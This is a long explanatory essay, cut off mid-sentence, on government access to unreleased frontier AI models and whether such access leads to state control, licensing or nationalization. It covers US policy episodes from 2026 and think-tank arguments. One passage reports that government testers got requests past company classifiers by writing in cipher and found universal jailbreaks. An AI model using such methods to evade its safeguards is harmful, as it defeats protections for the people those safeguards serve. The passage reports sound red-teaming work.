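# Government access to unreleased AI models and the risk of state control

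## What access and what control are in question

Government access to unreleased AI models means that state officials examine AI systems a company has built, and may already use, but has not released. The models at issue are the most capable ones, which a handful of American companies train, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. American and British officials already test some of these models before release, mostly by agreement with the developers. Some proposals would go further and let officials with security clearances, who must keep their findings secret, examine models while only the company's own staff are using them. Supporters think a state has to know what is being built on its territory. Critics fear that access will lead to officials deciding what companies build, who gets it and what it is used for. Both sides use "access" and "control" to mean very different things, so the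 terms need to be defined first.

### Why the best models stay inside for months

Delaney and Acharya (2025) explain in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that major commercial models stay internal for months before their public release. Developers spend part of that time testing and fixing them. OpenAI, for example, reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4.

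Companies withhold models partly for commercial reasons. A model that can do the work of engineers and researchers speeds up the company that has it, and selling the model would speed up competitors too. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the matter expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while only a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought a company would train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. Releasing the large model would let rivals distill it too.

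Another reason by late 2026 was that some staff doubted the newest models could be released safely at all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that both companies held models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that employees were debating whether to keep future models internal permanently. Anonymous insiders can exaggerate, and a company may benefit if people think its unreleased models are impressive. But some of the evidence is public. Mills points to an unreleased OpenAI model that helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs, and to the unreleased models behind the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

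The Hugging Face case also shows that an internal model can do harm, and the version staff use can be more dangerous than the one released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which companies often use in research. An internal system may also have permission to change experimental code, start training runs or call on other AI systems, none of which a company would allow a customer's chatbot to do on its servers. Governments mostly know only what companies choose to tell them about internal models, because these don't generate the user complaints, outside research and press reports that released models do.

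The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, uses the threat of espionage to argue for involving officials with clearances rather than any competent inspector. Chinese hackers who target internal models could learn more about them than US security leaders, who might discover that a model existed only after it was stolen. Intelligence agencies also know things about the thieves that they can share only through classified channels. Delaney and Acharya wanted earlier testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian office in the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, and thought that key company staff might need clearances as well. CAISI is small for such a job. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, put its budget at $10 million a year, about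 an eighth of its British counterpart's, and noted that it had recently changed its name to CAISSI.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 adopted a limited version of the idea, a voluntary government preview of models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that nobody has publicly explained what the preview consists of. This matters because "access" can mean anything from a slide deck to a full copy of the model.

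### Forms of access, from shallow to deep

The shallowest form is briefings and documents. The company describes the model and the officials never touch it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list of what such papers could usefully contain:

- scores on public tests of AI-research skill;
- the share of the company's computing that goes to running internal models;
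- how long the models work without human steering;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- who in the company can use the models.

An official who reads all this learns a lot about the pace of progress and can copy the papers, but can't use the model. He also has to trust the company's account. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to file confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that the state gets neither the underlying test data nor any independent way to check the summaries. The developer's worry at this level is commercial, because figures on computing could reveal a new training run long before release.

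The next kind of access is the right to query the model. The official sends requests to the company's servers and gets answers, much as a customer would. He can then test for himself what the model does and keep every answer. The answers may be the valuable part. A model that is good at finding software flaws will produce a list of them, which is as useful for breaking in as for patching. Answers in bulk can also help to train a rival model. The Cipher Brief mentions that some people claim the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with ChatGPT's answers. A company can cap the number of queries, log them and cut the connection. But logins do leak, including from government. Delaney and Acharya recount how in July 2025 a staffer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models of the AI company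 xAI.

Refusals prevent testers from learning much about a model's abilities, so evaluators ask for queries with safeguards reduced. They may get a helpful-only version, or the company may relax its classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute non-public versions of their classifiers. According to Charnock and colleagues, the government testers got requests past them by writing in cipher and also found "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat the safeguards on almost any subject. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. This form of access shows officials what the model can do and where its safeguards fail. It lets them copy little more than they could with the safeguards fully in place, apart from the methods for getting round them. But it greatly changes what they can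 use the model for, because a model that refuses nothing will help anyone with the login to carry out an intrusion, whether that person is a tester measuring the danger or an intelligence officer who wants the tool.

Officials working on a company's premises can see things they couldn't see remotely. David Rein, of the non-profit evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A briefing could not have covered them, since the company didn't know about them. Rein is not an official, but governments do put inspectors on site in other fields. Kwon and Casper cite the US nuclear regulator, whose inspectors at power plants have real-time access to monitoring data. An inspector inside an AI company would see how staff use a model, who overrides which rules, and many trade secrets. What the inspector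 could copy would depend on the site's rules. Although the inspector would see more than a remote tester, he might be able to do less with the model, because company staff would be sitting next to him.

Custody of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would give an agency both access and control. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. An agency that held them could run it without limits or logs, train away its refusals, adapt it to its own purposes and make more copies, without asking the developer, who would have no means of taking it back. The agency could also test the model more thoroughly than with any other form of access, though an on-site inspector would learn more about how the company uses it. A second copy of the weights would also give thieves another place to steal them from. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced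 in Congress in September 2025, would let regulators request code, training data and weights.

### Degrees of control

State control means the state's power to decide what a company builds, when the company releases it, who receives it or what they use it for. A state can have more or less of this power, regardless of who owns the company.

1. Seeing. Officials know what a model can do. In June 2026 the US government reportedly asked Meta to share its models for review, according to Moon (2026), in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*.
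2. Advising. Officials say what they would change and the developer may ignore them. The British and American reports on weak classifiers are an example.
3. Delaying release. The developer waits while officials look. RUSI gives the preview under the executive order as thirty days. A company that is ready to ship on day ten and waits for day thirty has lost twenty days, even though no law made it wait. If the habit hardens until nobody releases without official approval, the result is de facto licensing.
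4. Choosing recipients. By July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported.
5. Requiring use. The state makes a developer serve a purpose that it would refuse if it could. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the use of models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government then designated the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, so this is a case of pressure towards the degree and not of the state reaching it.
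6. Directing development. The state sets what gets built. In the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, the US Army set the task and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford.
7. Owning. In 2025 the US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. RUSI notes that Trump has favoured stakes in AI companies too.

The list runs roughly from weak to strong, but a government doesn't have to follow it in order. The Army directed DuPont's work without owning DuPont, while owning a tenth of Intel's shares does not by itself let anyone choose Intel's chip designs. The degrees can also overlap. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order formally controlled only who could receive the models, but Anthropic saw no clean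 way to comply and suspended both for every customer.

Nationalization, in which the company or its assets pass to the state, is the far end of owning on this scale. The Intel stake falls well short of it. Appropriation means that the state takes a model, a copy of it or the use of it without the developer's free agreement. Taking the use amounts to requiring use, and taking the model itself is a form of owning, even if the company stays in private hands. Appropriation can also happen while a government is formally only seeing a model. For example, an official who receives a helpful-only model for a safety test and quietly puts it to work for an intelligence agency has appropriated some of its use.

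Militarization means using a model for military and intelligence purposes. Because it is defined by purpose, it does not correspond to a fixed level of state control. A company that willingly sells its model to the army militarizes it without any state control. If the company is unwilling, militarization involves the state requiring use of the model, and if the army writes the specification, it involves the state directing development.

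### Soft nationalization

In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis gave the name "soft nationalization" to extensive government control of AI companies without a transfer of ownership. The group disagreed with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who had predicted that Washington would gather the companies into a single state project like the one that built the atomic bomb. It thought this unlikely because the parent companies were among the largest in the world, their AI work ran through the rest of their business, and American policymakers tended to trust private competition. It expected the government to introduce one control after another as its security worries grew. It listed thirteen sets of possible controls, including monitoring of a company's daily operations, limits on its customers and computing, rules for its staff and, at a later stage, government shareholdings.

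In replies to comments on the piece, the authors restated its main claim that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. If the government can control anything related to cyber operations and weapons, and keep the technology from China, they argued, it would gain little from buying the company and would avoid a lot of legal and political trouble by not doing so. One commenter objected that the obstacles to full nationalization are those of normal times, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would overcome them. The authors accepted that full nationalization might be the eventual result, but expected the state's involvement to build up over two to five years. Lutnick's order fits their view fairly well, since it determined who could use a model without changing who owned the company, but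 one case from one administration can't settle whether the process will stop short of ownership.

In this theory, concern about national security leads governments to intervene, and monitoring is one of the milder interventions. That makes it hard to tell whether access causes control. Suppose officials examine an internal model in March and block its release in May. The concern that led them to examine the model might have led them to block it even without access. The number of cases in which control followed access is therefore weak evidence that access caused it.

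The question is whether access to unreleased models makes a government more likely to delay releases, choose recipients, require use, direct development or take ownership than it would be if it faced the same models and had the same fears without access. Access could have no effect, or it could make control less likely if officials who can check for themselves feel less need to give orders. The effect could also depend on the form of access. An agency with custody of the weights already has the model, whereas one that receives a quarterly summary has nothing it could run.

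## The case that access leads to state control

People who warn that access leads to control generally expect voluntary sharing to turn into de facto licensing through repeated small requests. A company chooses to show officials its new model, the officials ask for a small change or a short delay, and the company agrees because refusing looks risky. Few of them predict that the state will seize a model. Most of those who made this argument in 2026 worked at American free-market think tanks and were writing about Executive Order 14409 and its voluntary preview. Many of them did not object to officials testing models.

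### How the critics put it

*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) argues that a government that vets models before release can demand something in return for its approval, because the developer can't earn revenue from a model until it is approved. The government might at first ask for safeguards against cyber weapons, and under a later president it might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel cites China as a precedent. The Chinese government began making internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and required security assessments of public AI services in 2023. Registration then became a licence, because regulators withheld approval until a model's politics satisfied them.

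Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics made a milder case on the day Trump signed the order. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he praised the order for keeping the review voluntary and rejecting licences. But he thought a review with classified benchmarks and final federal decisions was "exactly the sort of thing that can grow teeth later". Officials could use it to press developers about lawful content, draw them into surveillance that no statute allows, or slow the release of defensive tools.

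Other critics thought the order had become compulsory in practice within weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary approval system, and that the government proved this by forcing Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market and having OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6. According to the essay, nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to win approval. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* identifies the essay's author as Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan. Ball was about to join OpenAI, and by July he was its head of strategic futures, as Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) noted. He stressed that the views were his own, but the process he criticized had affected one of his future employer's models.

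Ball also predicted that the approach would break the AI industry within three to six months. Developers earn back the cost of training a model in the first months that it is widely sold, and investors are paying for data centres on the assumption of a roughly global market rather than a hundred approved companies. His prediction went untested because the government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models four days after the essay appeared, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported.

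The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with most of the essay, but in *The Once And Future Fable #5* he correctly predicted that the White House would let the models through after some delay. He thought blocking them would do too much damage. He had already called the order a licensing regime that no serious developer could realistically refuse, yet he preferred it to no policy. A president who wants to interfere can always sign another order, so stopping this one would not have removed the danger.

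The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, argues against state ownership of AI companies, not against government access to their models. It was prompted by Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the government to own half of the large AI companies and by reports that Trump's officials had discussed taking shares. Thierer holds that "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalization (equity stakes or profit-sharing) rest on the same premise, that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms to support and which technical approaches get developed, and that markets would no longer show which ideas work. If he is right, this explains why state control would be harmful, but not how letting government testers use unreleased models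 would lead to it.

### Testing or discretion

Most of these writers object to letting an official reject a model without having to give a reason, but none argues that officials should never look at one. Loesel wants CAISI to keep testing models by agreement before their release. Stout accepts voluntary review. Ball would have government-certified private auditors check whether each developer follows its own published safety plan, and would also let the security agencies run their own tests.

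The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published the fullest versions of this objection. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the process "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it may be worse than an open one. He dislikes how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but that agency has to decide on technical grounds and answer to Congress, whereas an AI developer in June 2026 had no published standard to meet and no way to appeal. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, judges the June order against three principles: people should know the rules, they should know them in advance, and officials should act only where they have clear authority. He finds that it falls short on all three, and expects developers to keep worrying about the next "creative" use of an old law.

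Some liberals share the free-market side's worry about discretion. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* imagines the White House, just before an election, naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner", which would give it access to a model before general release, and leaving out the Democrats. If the rules were secret, the public wouldn't know this had happened.

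Londoño, Frazier and the Center for American Progress all want Congress to write the rules. That would help less than it used to, because the president can now fire the heads of regulatory agencies at will under *Trump v. Slaughter*, a 6–3 Supreme Court ruling that Mowshowitz cites. Congress could still give a testing agency published criteria and let developers appeal to a court, but it probably couldn't stop a president from firing officials who applied the criteria in a way he disliked.

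### What a threat is worth

Underneath all of this is leverage, the ability to change a developer's decision by a threat or an offer, without a legal command. An invented example shows how little of a threat a government needs. Suppose officials ask a developer to hold back a model for thirty days, which would cost it $200 million in sales. If the developer refuses, they may suspend the model, which would cost it $2 billion. Call the probability that they carry out the threat *p*. A developer that cares only about the money complies when

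*p* × $2 billion > $200 million,

which means whenever *p* is above 10%. It can believe that the officials are almost certainly bluffing and still give in. At a probability of 15%, the expected loss from refusing is $300 million, and the delay costs only $200 million.

The officials can win a smaller request with a weaker threat. If they ask for ten days and the cost falls in proportion, to about $67 million, the threat works as long as the chance of suspension is above 3.3%.

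The argument so far assumes that a developer is safe once it complies, but real developers may not be. According to Londoño, Anthropic claimed that it had tested its model with government officials and received assurances before the restrictions came. A developer therefore has to consider how much complying reduces its risk. If the chance of suspension is 15% when it refuses and 8% when it complies, complying removes seven percentage points of risk, worth $140 million. Complying costs $200 million, so the developer does better to refuse. A government that punishes companies whether or not they cooperate may frighten all of them, but it gives them less reason to comply.

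Access to unreleased models could therefore increase state control by leading officials to ask for more, or by making it riskier to refuse them relative to complying. The critics describe five ways that one or the other might happen, some more convincing than others.

### Officials learn what is worth wanting

An agency has to know about a capability before it can ask for it, and it can find out by testing a model. Under the executive order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, leads the classified benchmarking of models' cyber skills. The NSA breaks into networks as part of its own work, so when it tests whether a model can do this, it also learns whether the model could be useful to it. Mowshowitz expected spy agencies to think first of their own needs, which was one reason he wanted CAISI in charge.

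Congressman Sam Liccardo wrote in May that the Pentagon was purging Anthropic's model from its computers while the NSA was installing it in its classified networks (*AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*, 2026). But the NSA could have decided it wanted the model from public information alone. Anthropic had announced in April what the first Mythos model could do, and the British government's testers had published their own evaluation.

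For released or well-advertised models, this channel probably adds little. It matters more for models that the company keeps quiet about, which are the kind cleared officials would see. It changes the number of requests, and perhaps their kind, since an agency that has watched a model find software flaws may ask to use it, not just to delay it. It doesn't change *p* directly, because wanting a model gives an official no new legal power over its developer.

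### A finding of danger gives officials a reason to act

A suspension is easier to defend, to a judge or to the president, if a government laboratory has written down why the model is dangerous. A developer that knows such a report exists should raise its estimate of *p*, the chance of suspension. In the invented example, if the test raised that estimate from 4% to 12%, the developer would accept a thirty-day delay that it would have refused before the test. Of the five channels, this one has the clearest effect on the bargain.

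In June, however, the government acted without a report. Frazier writes that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Londoño describes the official justification as verbal evidence, with no sign of an expert evaluation. Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz, says CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the episode. If Anthropic's account of its assurances is right, the government had tested the model and been satisfied, so the test neither caused nor prevented the suspension.

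That is good evidence that state control doesn't require inspection, but not that inspection is harmless, because Fable 5 was on sale. Amazon's staff could examine it, and anyone they told could call an official. They can't examine a model that only OpenAI's engineers are using. For internal models, the government's finding might be the only one from outside the company, and it would give the government a reason to act that it wouldn't otherwise have.

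### Agencies come to depend on early access

An agency that gets every model a month early can find and patch weaknesses in its own systems before attackers get the same tool. After a few years it will have planned its work around that month. A developer that then leaves the voluntary programme takes the month away from people responsible for national defence, who will not see leaving as a neutral commercial choice. Banks and power companies that receive models as trusted partners would have the same reason to complain.

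Nobody has had time to observe this under the executive order, because the administration reportedly finished the framework only in August 2026. The argument is plausible, but dependence should also give the developer some protection. An agency that needs a model would hurt itself by suspending it, which should make the threat less believable. That protection fails if officials can choose who is cut off, because an agency can then keep using the model while the developer loses other customers. When the government began to relax its order in June, it restored Mythos 5 to more than a hundred American institutions, including government agencies, but the public still had no access to Fable 5.

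So dependence adds to leverage mostly where officials already control the list of recipients. Without that power, the developer may hold the stronger hand.

### Staff and budgets form around the preview

Loesel thinks government chokepoints expand when nobody checks them, and Stout's remark about teeth relies on the same expectation. Once people have jobs, clearances and secret benchmarks, they look for reasons to keep them. From the other side of the debate, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licence but lays the groundwork for a mandatory regime.

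CAISI is a poor example of an empire-building bureaucracy. Its budget is tiny, and it received a stop-work order in the middle of the crisis it existed to handle. SmarterX's summary of Ball's essay also mentions that a person hired to lead it lost the job within days. The fear of an empire-building bureaucracy is more reasonable for the NSA, which has the money and standing that CAISI lacks.

The historical precedents are also weaker than they look, because none shows a voluntary inspection turning into state control. China required registration from the start, so officials there were adding conditions to a power they already had. Stout's two examples began as attempts at control. They are the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American plan for an encryption device to which the government would hold a spare key, and the export controls on encryption from the same period.

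Much of the pressure to make the preview compulsory came from people with no budget at stake. Days before the White House was first due to sign the order, Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from Trump's movement asked for mandatory testing. An analysis in Just Security later called the lack of compulsion the order's main flaw. They would have wanted compulsion even if there had been no preview, but a working preview makes their demand easier to meet, because Congress or the president would only have to change "may" to "must". An analyst at the Cato Institute describes another route, in which procurement rules, liability norms and the expectations of private firms make a voluntary standard compulsory without a vote.

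Londoño also argued that each step makes the next one harsher. He wrote in the *Washington Examiner* in May that an administration that gave up light regulation of current models was likely to enact still tougher rules when stronger models arrived, as he thought they would. But fear of stronger models might produce those rules whether or not the government had inspectors.

### The developer fears what officials know or may say

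Officials may never need to threaten a company to change how it releases a model. Before launching GPT-5.6 on June 26, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's abilities. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

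The suspension very likely influenced OpenAI's decision, but the report offers no direct evidence of the company's reasons. OpenAI may also have shared the worry about cyber attacks or wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer. Unlike the suspension, the preview let officials know about the launch while a delay would still cause little disruption. If they had learned of GPT-5.6 from the news on launch day, they would have had to take a product away from people who were already using it, and they might have hesitated. Early access makes it easy for officials to make a modest request, and the arithmetic above shows that developers have the most reason to grant modest requests.

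Secret testing could also give officials informal leverage over developers. If an official hinted that a model had failed a classified test, customers might leave, and the developer could not answer the hint because the test is secret and most of its staff have no clearance. ICLE's complaint about classified benchmarks applies fully here. Inspection alone would create this leverage, even if the government had no power to suspend anything. However, a cleared official who dropped such a hint would break his duty of secrecy, which may be a crime. No official is publicly known to have used a test result in this way.

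### What would separate inspection from legal power

Commerce Secretary Lutnick could have sent his letter even if no official had ever seen an unreleased model, because it relied on export control law. Lawfare describes the order as the first enforcement of such controls on access to an AI model, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* warns that the government can now use the same method against any developer that becomes inconvenient. On this view, the threat of state control comes from legal powers and public alarm, and government access to unreleased models makes little difference.

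Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, argue that the lack of a settled process makes overreach more likely. They wrote a week before Trump signed the order, just after he had called off the first signing. They predict that without agreed rules, officials would get access through back channels on terms that changed from case to case. Then an AI-enabled attack would come, and a White House under great pressure would do whatever it could put together in a few days. They admit that a voluntary scheme can become the template for a compulsory one and that choosing trusted partners gives officials leverage, but they think a settled process is worth these risks.

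The suspension in June looks like the improvisation they feared, but it doesn't settle the argument in their favour. Trump had signed the order ten days earlier, and the agencies were still working out the details. The process failed to restrain the government, but it might have done so if it had been finished.

*Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) offers a different reading through a parable in which a drug company skips a voluntary safety review, some patients fall ill, and an angry government bans the drug. If Anthropic's case was like that, officials were punishing the company for keeping them out, and more access would have meant less control. Londoño also concludes that companies that avoid the tests can expect retaliation. But he reports that Anthropic says it did the testing, and if that is true, the parable doesn't fit. R Street adds that the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5,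 which the government left alone. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February, and that hostility might explain the difference better than how much access either company gave.

Telling these explanations apart would require comparing two models with similar abilities, legal exposure and news coverage, only one of which officials had examined. If inspection creates leverage, one would expect officials to make more demands about the model they examined, and to base them on what the testers found. A request to delay a launch over a flaw that no journalist or outside researcher had reported would be strong evidence of this. If the law and public alarm create the leverage, one would expect officials to make similar demands about both models, prompted by frightening headlines. A case in which a developer delayed a launch at officials' request, despite having shown them nothing, would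 support this explanation.

OpenAI's concession doesn't show which explanation is right. The company had shown officials its model and had also just watched them suspend a rival's, so it would be expected to give way under either one. An internal model the public has never heard of would be a much better test, because there is no public alarm about it. If officials examined such a model and then told the company to change or withhold it, it would be hard to rule out inspection as the cause. Outsiders could recognize such a case only if someone published the dates of the test and the request, and the administration has declined to publish even the framework.

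## The case for state control, and the case against it

Critics of the June order mostly assume that state control of frontier AI would do harm. Some people want state control, or think it less bad than leaving the technology with the companies. If they are right, the possibility that access could lead to control is no objection to access and might even be a reason to grant it.

### The security case

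The best-known case for state control comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a person can, by 2027 or 2028. Convergence Analysis rejected his prediction of a single state project. He expected a frightening demonstration first, such as a model hacking critical systems on its own. Around 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington would grow scared and the companies would agree to merge their efforts "voluntarily", a word he put in quotation marks himself. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. The state wouldn't have to own anything, since the companies could work for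 the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

He called this a forecast, but he also thought the alternative was worse. He believed a company could keep China's intelligence services away from its weights only by vetting and monitoring its researchers and guarding its data centres, which would require help from American intelligence agencies. If China stole the weights, the United States would lose its lead and any time to work on safety. He also expected superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in existence, and democracies don't let chief executives command such weapons. He doubted that competing companies would stop for three months over ambiguous test results, but thought a project with a clear lead could.

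The events of 2026 fit the first half of Aschenbrenner's forecast better than the second. Unreleased models attacked Hugging Face, the NSA started using Anthropic's Mythos, and officials began to decide who could have new models. But in November the companies were still private rivals, and nobody had moved their researchers to a secure site. Aschenbrenner gave the government until 2028, so his forecast could still come true.

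Some readers doubted the reasoning from the start. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, which governments simply buy, often without being the largest customer. The comparison works if several firms sell roughly the same product, but less well if a lead of a few months could decide a war, as Aschenbrenner believes. Atomic weapons offered that kind of advantage, and the Atomic Energy Act kept them in government hands. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that his forecast helps create the danger it describes by leading governments to see AI as a matter of military survival.

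Anthropic's own caution has given supporters of state control another argument. The company kept Mythos from general release and offered it only to selected organizations. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), it thereby "conceded the central premise behind state control", which is that some capabilities matter too much for an ordinary product launch. But Anthropic conceded only that somebody had to decide who could have Mythos. Supporters of state control still have to argue separately that officials would decide better. If calling a model dangerous counts as an argument for state control, companies that want to stay independent will also be tempted to say less about the danger, and officials will have more need to examine the models themselves.

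Like Convergence Analysis, The Cairo Review expects US government control to grow in stages. The government would first gain access to the models, then set conditions on releases, and then run classified development. It would resort to outright nationalization only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. Nationalization could become more likely if officials found out too late about a training run or a jump in ability. In this account, access is therefore the first stage of control, but it could also help prevent nationalization.

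The same essay explains why even the Chinese government, which has far more power over its companies than the US government does, might not want to seize them. A nationalized lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind despite having the state's computers. An American project that confined its researchers to a secure site would run the same risk.

### The democratic case

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies from their owners, for reasons that have little to do with China. He argued this in a column for the news site Zeteo at the end of October 2026 and republished it on November 2 as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. Some readers had thought he was proposing a bailout, and one pointed him to the French nationalizations of the 1980s, in which the state paid industry huge sums. Ackerman replied that the AI companies' owners should get nothing.

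Ackerman starts with what the AI companies' own people say. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman reads a draft bill that Anthropic supports as letting regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. The public can't see into the labs, so it can't tell whether they are building something that could wipe out humanity or inflating their share price. Ackerman calls this a question of sovereignty and thinks the government could intervene using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

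Ackerman's complaint about visibility supports inspection at least as well as confiscation. Officials with security clearances could find out which of his two suspicions is right, although their duty of secrecy would stop them from telling the public. His reliance on the Defense Production Act is a bigger problem. He wants the people to win, but the act gives its powers to the president, so Donald Trump or a later president would be acting on the people's behalf.

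Senator Bernie Sanders would leave the companies running and make the public a major shareholder, to gain control as well as money. His bill would charge AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, as Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. A seven-member commission would manage the shares and use their votes to block decisions that hurt the public, according to his Senate office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

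The version that interested Trump was mainly about money. OpenAI's Sam Altman first raised the idea of federal stakes with him in 2025, according to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI was discussing a gift of 5% of its shares, then worth nearly $43 billion. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* explained that Altman wanted every American developer to put the same percentage into a public fund like the one that pays Alaskans a dividend from oil. The government's Intel shares came without board seats, but its "golden share" in US Steel lets it veto plant closures and other decisions even though it holds no equity.

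Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), saw the 5% offer as Trump demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. The offer became public about three weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline, which fits that reading. But Altman had suggested the idea a year earlier, so the suspension can't be the whole explanation.

Senator Angus King asked, in Chalfant's *Government stakes in AI* (2026), whether a government would pass a rule that cut the profits of a company it partly owned. The same objection applies to testing unreleased models, because a government with $43 billion in OpenAI shares would lose money if its testers found a reason to delay OpenAI's next model. Equal stakes in every company would remove the government's motive to favour one over another, but would strengthen its motive to let them all release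 their models.

None of these plans had got far by November. In a TIME interview, Trump said "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic had reportedly held no talks about a stake. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, which may help Sanders, but Democratic senator John Fetterman had said Sanders's proposal sounded "communist" (Chalfant 2026, *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*). The day after the election, an OpenAI executive discussed employee ownership and profit-sharing in a published policy agenda (Jolyen 2026, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*).

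### What a single project would change

Shareholdings would leave several companies competing, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan would merge them. The research group Forethought concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a merger would probably be harmful on balance, but said that nobody should be confident either way.

Security is the main attraction. One project has fewer systems to defend than several companies do, and the government could give it protection that no company can buy. But it would also be a much bigger prize. Suppose, to invent some figures, that four companies each have a 10% chance of losing their weights in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is

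1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

A single project with the same 10% risk would cut the overall risk of theft by more than two thirds. But if merging the projects attracted enough extra attackers to push the single project's risk above 34%, theft would become more likely. Forethought thinks centralization would do more to stop minor thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a hardened target and would be more motivated to try. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

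Merging the American companies into one project would end most of the racing between them, although teams inside the project could still race each other. It would also end some useful rivalry, since competitors look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to seem responsible. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead and give the project's staff time to stop and check their work, but China might merge its own companies in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down.

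A longer lead improves safety only if someone chooses to use the extra time for safety, and a government that founded a project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether to centralize, but proposes safeguards to address this problem. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the developers would have to make the case that continuing was safe, and a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress could refuse permission. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk weren't also measuring it. Without safeguards like these, a state project has no obvious reason to spend more on safety than a company does.

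A state project would do most to reduce the number of outsiders who could misuse a model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared a US national project with today's light regulation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, and the ratings are their own judgements:

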